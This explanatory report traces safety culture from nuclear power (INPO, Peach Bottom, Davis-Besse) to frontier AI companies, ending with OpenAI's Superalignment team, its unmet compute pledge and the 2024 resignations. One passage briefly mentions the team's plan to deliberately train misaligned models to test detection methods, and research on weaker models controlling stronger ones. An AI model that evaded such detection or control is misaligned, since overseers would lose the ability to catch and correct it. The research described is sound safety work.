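# Safety culture in AI companies: leadership, safety staff and outside pressure

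## What safety culture means and how it is measured

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, habits and incentives that determine how an organisation deals with danger in practice. The term comes from nuclear power, and engineers, psychologists and regulators have since applied it to aviation, oil, medicine and artificial intelligence. Safety culture includes behaviour that written rules leave open, such as whether an engineer who notices something odd mentions it, and whether a manager who hears about it will hold up the schedule.

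Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They still decide much for themselves about which dangers to test for and when a model is safe enough to release. Many have published a safety framework, a policy stating which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards it then requires. How well a company follows this policy when it faces a deadline or a competitor's launch depends on its executives, who apply the policy, and on its safety staff, the employees whose main work is to find, reduce or report the dangers of its AI. People outside the company also try to influence its decisions through the press, protests, boycotts, published scores, lawsuits and legislation, but whether this pressure changes anything is a separate question.

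### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) is a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Faulty parts alone could not account for that accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leadership had demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and that the industry passed over design flaws in its haste. Just before the accident, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The test then fell to a late shift whose workers did not recognise the hazard the delay had created.

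The term had spread without an agreed meaning, as INSAG admitted when it returned to the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. That report defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, above all else, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

Much of INSAG-4 concerns senior leaders. It says that safety must be able to override production and project schedules, and that bonuses must not depend on output alone. It expects large operators to have an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. Managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches staff to hide mistakes. Staff should have a questioning attitude, because INSAG held that good procedures are not enough when people follow them mechanically.

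INSAG's definition describes only a good culture, so an operator with terrible habits would, by its wording, have no safety culture at all. INSAG also foresaw that every organisation would insist it already did all this. The neutral sense of the term, in which every company has a safety culture of some kind, works better for comparing companies.

### Levels, components and drift

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as procedures, meetings and who signs what. Espoused beliefs and values are what people say they stand for. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that people act on but no longer notice. Schein's advice, which appears in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, was to look for places where people's conduct doesn't match their stated values, and then work out what drives the conduct.

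Uber's self-driving unit is an example of such a mismatch. Its test cars carried a human driver who was meant to take over from the software when needed. In March 2018 one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver was looking at a phone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States. The Board named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little to prevent them from becoming complacent when the software was driving, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". In Schein's terms, the espoused value was human oversight and the artefact was a driver under little supervision. Uber's conduct suggests an underlying assumption that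 the software would seldom need help.

The British psychologist James Reason asked a more practical question: what does an organisation need for its managers to know the real state of their hazards? He named four components. In a reporting culture, people admit errors and report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Kroll and colleagues give a counterexample from Meta, whose chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News". A just culture distinguishes honest error from recklessness, so that people can report honest errors without fear. The Uber crash tested that distinction when prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. An organisation that investigates only the driver's conduct learns nothing about how it supervises drivers.

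In Reason's flexible culture, authority and information can move outside their usual channels when danger is sudden. OpenAI's early safety framework, for example, let safety researchers "fast-track" a warning to leadership if a severe risk developed quickly. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of emergency planning. The last component, a learning culture, means that the organisation changes what it does. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, treat the written post-mortem after a failure as a central part of their job. An organisation can be good at reporting problems and still fail to learn from them. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's own researchers had found that Instagram harmed the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored the findings.

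The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a culture gets worse without anyone deciding that it should. She studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. A few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Shuttles had returned safely from earlier flights with damaged seals, and people at NASA and its contractor had come to regard that damage as acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

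An AI company could drift in the same way with its release tests. Suppose a team ships a model with one safety test unfinished and promises to complete it later. Nothing bad happens, so the next team leaves two unfinished, and within a year unfinished tests no longer delay a release. Dobbe cites the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who concluded from decades of research that such drift is predictable, especially where pressure to save money dominates.

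These ideas draw heavily on studies of disasters, which is a weakness. An investigator who already knows that an organisation failed will find warnings in its files, but hardly anyone checks the files of organisations that had the same habits and no accident. Survey research partly avoids this problem because it covers workplaces with few accidents as well as those with many.

### How assessors measure culture

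Surveys measure safety climate, which is how much staff say their organisation values safety. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, sort the usual questions under headings such as management commitment, training and rewards, the support of supervisors, and work pressure. They also distinguish two ways to use the answers. A researcher can relate each person's view to that person's own accidents, or can average the views of a team or plant and relate the average to the whole group's accidents. The second method requires that members of the group broadly agree, because otherwise the average doesn't represent a shared view.

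Surveys are cheap to run, but researchers have never agreed on what they should measure. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that some questionnaires measured one factor and others measured twelve. Surveys also cannot show whether employees' views of their managers are accurate.

Assessors who want more than opinions can visit the organisation. In the IAEA's assessments, as Wasil and colleagues describe them, international experts go to the plant, watch people work, read documents, interview and survey the staff, and examine the organisation's record of past decisions. INSAG-4 ends with a long list of questions for this purpose, and the best of them are hard to answer with a slogan. Can managers name a case in which someone's attitude to safety decided a promotion? What standing does the senior manager for safety have compared with the heads of other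 functions? When safety delayed the restart of a reactor, did managers use the occasion to show staff that safety comes first?

Records of past decisions deserve the most weight, because someone had to give something up to make those decisions, unlike when answering a questionnaire. But outsiders usually see only decisions that the company chose to disclose or that were revealed by a leak, a lawsuit or a departing employee.

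### What the accident studies found

Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety in a meta-analysis. The studies came from steel mills, hospitals, chemical plants, shops, the military and other workplaces. The table gives their main results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative figure in the last column means fewer accidents and injuries. The researchers corrected the figures for unreliable measurement, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw ones.

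| What the studies measured | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, individual views | .49 (15,327 people) | −.14 (27,639 people) |
| Safety climate, group views | .51 (598 groups) | −.39 (421 groups) |
| Management commitment, individual views | .40 (5,823 people) | −.21 (3,222 people) |
| Management commitment, group views | .51 (233 groups) | −.36 (80 groups) |
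| Leadership in general | .31 (3,537 people) | −.16 (1,585 people) |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. For individual climate and accidents that is about 2 per cent, and for group climate about 15 per cent. So climate has a modest link with accidents, and the link is clearer when a whole group shares the same perceptions. Christian and colleagues argue that this is because people's perceptions agree only when something real and consistent in the workplace leads them to. Part of the difference may be statistical, since averaging over a group smooths out the luck in who gets hurt.

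Group climate correlated more strongly with accidents in medical and official records (−.42) than with accidents that workers reported themselves (−.21), although the second figure comes from just two small samples. This is evidence against the objection that climate and accidents are correlated because the same people reported both, and gloomy people report more of everything bad.

The entry for leadership covers how good a boss someone is in general, including whether the boss inspires people and gets on with them. Management commitment is more relevant to a dispute over safety, and its link with accidents is somewhat stronger. Beus and colleagues likewise found that perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries among the parts of safety climate. But both teams measured what employees believe their managers value, and neither recorded what managers gave up for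 safety.

Christian and colleagues distinguished compliance, the safe behaviour that an employer requires, from participation, which is voluntary and includes speaking up, whistle-blowing and pushing for changes. Leadership correlated at .24 with compliance and .35 with participation, while individual climate correlated at .48 with compliance and .59 with participation. The margins of error overlap, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, leaders have more influence over voluntary behaviour than required behaviour, which matters for safety staff because warnings about a new kind of danger tend to be voluntary.

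None of this shows whether safety climate affects injuries or injuries affect climate. Many researchers had surveyed climate and then compared it with injuries from the months or years before the survey. Beus and colleagues pointed out that this design tests whether injuries affect climate, because the injuries came first. When they separated these studies from those that measured climate first, injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. People who have seen colleagues get hurt reasonably conclude that management doesn't care much about safety. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −.33 when the survey came first and −.22 when the injuries did. However, Clarke had combined individual and group studies, which Beus and colleagues analysed separately.

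They also found that the link between climate and later injuries weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and that questionnaires covering other matters as well as climate produced inflated correlations. Injury counts are unreliable too. A US government audit in 2009 suggested that workers leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, some for fear of discipline and some to keep a bonus. *How is safety climate formed?* (He et al., 2019) calls climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but there is less evidence that improving a climate would prevent accidents.

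### What is different in an AI company

Almost all of this research concerns injuries such as falls, burns and cuts. Even in heavy industry, the rate of such injuries is a poor predictor of catastrophe. Anderson (2004) noted that at British sites with major hazards, the rate of lost-time injuries did not correlate significantly with how often dangerous material escaped. AI companies present three further difficulties.

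The AI industry has no agreed accident statistics. A nuclear plant can count unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses and the hours a safety system was out of service, and INSAG-4 recommends that it do so. AI companies disclose incidents, but they share no definition of an incident and no measure of exposure from which to calculate a rate. Test scores tend to be used instead. One such score is the AUC, the area under a curve that shows how well a model performs. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues object that a high score describes a component, while harm arises from how people, software and organisations interact.

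The hazards also change with each model. A reactor operator can train for decades on much the same machine, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the dangers a company avoided last year may no longer be the main ones. If safety climate predicts injuries less well over longer periods in a steel mill, it should be an even weaker predictor where the product keeps changing.

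In most of the climate studies, the people surveyed were the people at risk, and Christian and colleagues define individual climate by reference to a worker's own well-being. The harm from an AI model falls mostly on people outside the company, so employees can truthfully report feeling safe while their product endangers others. The standard list of climate factors includes dealings with people outside the work group, under the name "boundary management", but Christian and colleagues found no studies of it that they could use.

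### Culture as evidence and culture as a tool

Wasil and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to take culture into account. Their proposal builds on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a high-risk AI system would have to prove "affirmative safety", which means showing that its activities keep each kind of risk below a threshold set by the regulator. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for biological weapons. Most of the evidence would be technical, covering the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. The regulator could also require evidence of safety culture, or a sufficiently high score in an independent assessment modelled on the IAEA's.

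A culture score cannot show that a risk is as low as 1 in 100,000. The strongest correlation in the table between safety climate and accidents is −.39, and it concerns ordinary workplace injuries. A bad score could still be useful in a safety case, because the company's own staff produce much of the technical evidence. If they are afraid to report an awkward test result, a regulator should trust the whole safety case less.

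Once a licence depends on a safety culture score, companies also have a reason to manage the score. Dobbe warns that people may change their behaviour when they expect an audit, and INSAG meant its questions for self-examination, explicitly not as a yes/no checklist. The problem already exists for AI companies, because outside groups publish scores for their risk culture.

Kroll and colleagues go further and question the wish to deploy culture at all. Borrowing from the sociologist Susan Silbey, they complain that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. They argue that a culture makes certain acts possible and respectable, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but people still have to perform them. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. They apply the same reasoning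 to the official critics some companies appoint. Experiments with devil's advocates have found little effect when the rest of the team sees the dissent as a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection and influence over decisions may create only the appearance of scrutiny.

Their positive example is the "error budget" used in site reliability engineering. Leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and a team that has used up its allowance must postpone new features. Executives can overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a post-mortem. They acknowledge that the example is limited, because an online business loses money when its service goes down and so already has an interest in reliability. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they argue, the constraints have to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

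The two papers differ sharply on which dangers matter. Wasil and colleagues begin with the possible extinction of humanity, while Kroll and colleagues reject that framing as a distraction from harms in real systems. They are closer on culture. Both groups would look at what an organisation has done when safety required it to give something up, and would not accept a policy document as enough evidence.

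### Four questions, and how to tell whether pressure worked

Four questions bring the idea down to things that an outsider can check.

1. What did the leaders give up for safety? Leadership commitment, in the sense that matters here, is what those in charge do at a cost to themselves or the company: a delayed launch, a lost contract, computing power handed to safety research.
2. What could the safety staff decide, and how long did they stay? A team that can stop a release differs from one that can only advise. Length of service matters because experience leaves with people. Shannon and colleagues, reviewing workplace studies in 1997, found lower injury rates where turnover was low and staff had served longer. Staying proves little by itself, however, since people also stay for the pay, and some resign because they take the danger seriously.
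3. Who applied pressure, and by what means? A lawsuit can force out documents and a boycott can cost revenue, whereas an open letter may do neither.
4. What changed as a result? A change of conduct in the direction that critics demanded is a concession. A new statement of values is not one until somebody acts on it.

The hard part of the fourth question is establishing "as a result", because companies often change their policies and critics like to claim the credit. Three kinds of evidence help to show whether criticism led to a change.

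Timing is the first thing to check because it is the easiest. A change caused by pressure has to come after it, and a short gap is stronger evidence than a long one. Even a short gap can mislead if the company had already planned the change, so it is worth looking for drafts and earlier announcements.

The reasons people gave at the time are stronger evidence, though how strong depends on who gave them and to whom. A company may deny that critics influenced a decision, to avoid encouraging more criticism, or may thank them for a decision it had made anyway. Internal messages and sworn testimony are better evidence than a press release.

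The strongest test of whether outside pressure changed a company is to compare it with a similar company that did not face that pressure. If a rival that nobody had criticised made the same change in the same month, the cause was probably something else, perhaps a new law or technical finding. The test is weaker in AI because there are only a handful of frontier companies and they watch one another closely. A campaign against one may frighten the others into making the same change, and the comparison would then hide a real effect.

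Accidents make all three tests harder to interpret. A serious incident draws attention from journalists, lawyers and legislators, but it also alarms people inside the company, just as injuries change what factory workers think of their managers. A reform a month later may result partly from outside pressure and partly from that alarm. Nobody can say how much the pressure added without a record of the internal argument, or a similar incident elsewhere that drew no outside attention.

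## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nine months later the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body through which they inspect and grade one another. Writers on AI often look to the nuclear industry for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it, though many of them concern weapons and treaties rather than power plants. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before quitting in 2026, has also cited the nuclear example.

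### Why the utilities founded INPO

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its first recommendation was that the industry "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations" and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later. This account comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for the oil industry.

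Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of what followed the Three Mile Island accident. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterward, the utilities understood that the public and the government would judge all of them by the worst one. One careless operator could put every other company out of business, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants.

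Their shared reputation gave nuclear companies a motive to prevent accidents, but it could also lead them to hide bad practice. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

### How INPO judges a plant

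The oil spill commission described how INPO inspected plants around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, then took a week or two to write up their findings and go over them with INPO's president. On site, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how staff reported and fixed problems. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they taught people to tick boxes.

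INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives, 26 at the time, in a private room and told them the grade of every site. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Companies with strong plants sometimes lent staff to weak plants.

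Grades also affected insurance costs. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own, which charges less for plants with better grades. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no utility had tried the alternative.

The power to close a plant belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, not to INPO. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. Trout cites research, some of it by Rees, arguing that companies keep up this kind of self-policing only while they fear stricter regulation.

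Chief executives made substantial concessions under this system. They let competitors' staff into their plants, let their peers hear their worst results, and lent out many of their own people. INPO's head, Jim Ellis, put the total lent at some 13,000 experts over the years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The executives also agreed that INPO would not lobby for them. The oil spill commission thought this essential, because the American Petroleum Institute had both lobbied for oil companies and written their safety standards, which one industry representative said had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

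After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from the United States and other countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It runs peer visits similar to those of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the two organizations exchange operating data.

### Peach Bottom

INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company passed the letter to the NRC at Pate's request, with a covering note by Austin (1988), a company executive.

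In December 1984, INPO's inspectors first reported a decline. They told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer about "a pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors" to confront or correct poor work. The company drew up an improvement programme. INPO returned a year later, earlier than its normal schedule, and gave the plant a 5. At the meeting that followed, management was so defensive that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, Pate met privately with the chief executive and chief operating officer. The NRC also complained, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

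The company also hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the shifts' behaviour to management and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. The agency received the information on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). It ordered the plant to shut down one week later.

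Interviews from the company's internal investigation, which Pate summarised for the board, contained worse allegations than the company had passed on to INPO. Everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. At other times the room had fewer people than the rules required. Operators played video games and had rubber-band fights, and one crew laughed as they threw out a quality inspector.

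The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but INPO appears to have played a smaller role, since it had been warning the company for more than two years, while the NRC acted within a week of the tip. The commission also reported that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. The insurer, NEIL, was entitled to see the bad reports too, because the company had agreed in November 1984 to share INPO's evaluations of its plants as a condition of insurance. It took six contractors who saw operators sleeping on shift and a regulator with the power to act to stop the practice, after grades, letters, private meetings and an insurer had failed to do so.

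INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. The company blamed the operators, and removed supervisors and the plant manager but nobody at headquarters. It cited the good ratings of its other nuclear plant, Limerick, as evidence that headquarters was sound. Pate replied that Limerick was the exception, since it was new and the company had staffed it with proven people. In October 1987 the company announced a reorganisation. When INPO's team presented more problems that month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

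Pate told the board that moving the same managers to new posts would change little, and that it should hold the people at the top accountable. Pate also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but said that senior management accepted full responsibility. Several top executives then lost their jobs. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

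INPO deserves part of the credit, but it had blamed management since 1984 without any such result. This time, the company had a plant it could not restart without the NRC's permission. The agency fined the company $1.25 million, then a record, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989.

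The General Electric engineers' case led Pate to think that watchers from outside the normal chain of command weaken managers' sense of responsibility. Pate also thought that resentment of the engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. That may be right, but the engineers also supplied the evidence that shut the plant, even though they could give no orders and had been there only a few months.

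### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which held. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this near miss the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

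Existing knowledge was enough to find the hole. NRC inspectors concluded that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to spot them, Nuclear Engineering International reported. FirstEnergy said its staff knew the tubes in the lid would eventually crack but expected older plants to have the problem first. The NRC replied that the company's attitude had really been that it "can't happen".

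The regulator, the NRC, had failed too. It had let the plant postpone shutting down for an inspection of those tubes. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) that the NRC had given the plant little attention because other plants were causing more trouble. According to the US Energy Department's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force faulted the NRC, the owner and the industry for not following up on what they already knew from other plants.

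INPO existed to prevent failures like that last one. Its inspectors visited each plant about every two years, so they had probably been inside Davis-Besse at least once while the lid was corroding. INPO does not publish its grades, but the oil spill commission reported that no site had received a 5, the lowest grade, since the late 1980s. So Davis-Besse did not get a 5 either before or after the corrosion was discovered. INPO later warned its members in a confidential report that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned what the industry's own inspectors thought only because somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times*.

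FirstEnergy kept the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and made changes to its safety culture. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### What the safety record can show

The industry's figures still improved a great deal. In 2010 Ellis testified that a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible power in a year in the 1980s and 91 per cent by 2010. He said automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six.

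It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from a better culture, because regulation tightened at the same time and operators gained decades of experience with the same machines. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and stronger enforcement after the accident, and traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements that opposed new plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, though a model can only partly make up for the missing comparison.

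The figures also measure things utilities had reason to want anyway. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Reliability and protection from disaster overlap, but the averages were improving while Davis-Besse was corroding.

Major accidents are too rare to show whether nuclear plants became safer after Three Mile Island. The United States has had no similar accident since 1979, but even if such accidents happened at random, once every 30 years on average, there would be about a one in five chance of going 47 years without one.

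### How AI companies compare

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was helped by the fact that an accident at one nuclear company harmed the others, and that operators ran a mature design and answered to a licensing authority. Frontier AI companies are also harmed to some extent by one another's accidents, but they have neither a mature design nor a licensing authority.

AI companies share a reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that one company's disaster could bring public anger and harsh regulation on all of them. If so, each company is tempted to save money on safety and let its rivals bear most of the damage. AI companies have no shared insurer like NEIL, and no law obliges them to pay for one another's accidents. Nuclear operators have had that obligation since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act to make all of them contribute after a major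 accident at any plant. Trout points out that they still did not police one another until Three Mile Island. The possibility of having to pay was apparently too remote to change their behavior.

Competition makes this incentive even weaker in AI. In INPO's early years, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories and had little to gain from a neighbour's trouble. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one company can benefit from another's minor scandal. Inspectors from a similar body for AI would see companies' trade secrets, and agreements between the companies could breach antitrust law. The oil spill commission raised both problems when it considered a body like INPO for the drilling industry.

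INPO's inspectors could recognise bad practice because reactor designs were mature and they ran similar reactors at their own plants. AI models change too fast for an inspector from a rival company to have that advantage, but some of INPO's work would carry over. At Peach Bottom, its inspectors asked whether supervisors corrected poor work and whether bad news reached the top, and those questions don't depend on the technology. A problem like the one at Davis-Besse would be harder to catch, because the danger there was technical and even experienced people overlooked it.

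Judging by Peach Bottom, the most important difference from nuclear power is that no American law requires a company to hold a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. An AI version of INPO would therefore have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to when a chief executive ignored it. AI companies have set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout wants the government to require insurance against catastrophes, in a form that pushes the companies into a mutual insurer where they could vote on one another's conduct. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary bodies because these can draw on the companies' own expertise, but they also address some of their recommendations to regulators.

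Newer nuclear companies offer a closer comparison to AI companies. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. Three Mile Island persuaded the established utilities to submit to one another's inspections, but the newer companies have had no such accident. The NRC, which made INPO's warnings effective at Peach Bottom, is also planning to do less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive" than the agency's own, and has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect plants less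 often.

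## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its successors, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the engineers who saw operators asleep at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, safety staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had no regulator to take their evidence to. They depended on what their own leaders would give them. In July 2023 those leaders promised a dedicated team called Superalignment, four years of work, and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months. OpenAI has since closed two more teams that dealt with the arrival of very capable AI, and the people who led all three have left. Critics conclude that the company lost interest in safety, while OpenAI says it has moved safety staff closer to important decisions.

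### The pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The standard methods relied on humans to judge a model's output, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check that system, the researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods detected them.

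OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Secured to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, so the commitment would not grow with the company. The wording also did not specify how the computing power would be spread over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it in the last year.

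These readings differ widely. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, providing a fifth of the 2023 amount each year would take 20 per cent of the total in the first year and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. Providing 5 per cent of the 2023 amount each year would take about 0.6 per cent in the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of its promise while using almost none of its computing power on the problem by the end.

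### How much the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the 2023 amount of computing power. The team drew on the ordinary research budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

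Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and they may have sympathised with the team. But they agreed with one another and with Leike's public account, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources gave no figure for what the team received, so the reporting supports only the claim that it was far less than 20 per cent.

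US senators later wrote to OpenAI to ask what steps it was taking to provide the 20 per cent or, failing that, what percentage it did devote to safety research. The company replied that it would keep its promise "over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported, and that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also described the pledge as covering safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Neither statement included a figure for how much OpenAI had devoted so far.

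The 2023 announcement partly supports this reading. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so critics who say it promised the whole fifth of the computing power to Superalignment overstate the case. However, OpenAI reserved that computing power for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and described safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work now counts towards the fifth, the promise has become much easier to keep.

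The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI closed the team before the first was over. If OpenAI had planned to spend most of the computing power at the end, it would not have broken its promise by May 2024, but nothing in Kahn's reporting suggests that it had such a plan.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's strongest formal safeguard was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business. Most directors had no financial stake in the company, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Salib (2024) writes in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the directors did not trust Altman to be candid about safety. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever expressed regret, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever and several other directors then lost their seats.

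With this, the Superalignment team lost its best advocate. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Five of them said access got worse after November, while a sixth said the team had struggled from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, since executives may have been refusing requests all along and refused more of them after Sutskever stopped working.

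The crisis also changed what safety staff could expect from the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, said the removal of three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI "sort of sealed the deal". He had no access to the negotiations and was giving an employee's view of them. Still, the directors had used their strongest power against the chief executive and lost, so researchers considering a complaint to the board could conclude that it was unlikely to help.

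### The break-up of May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. In his farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike expressed no such confidence in his, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached "a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them.

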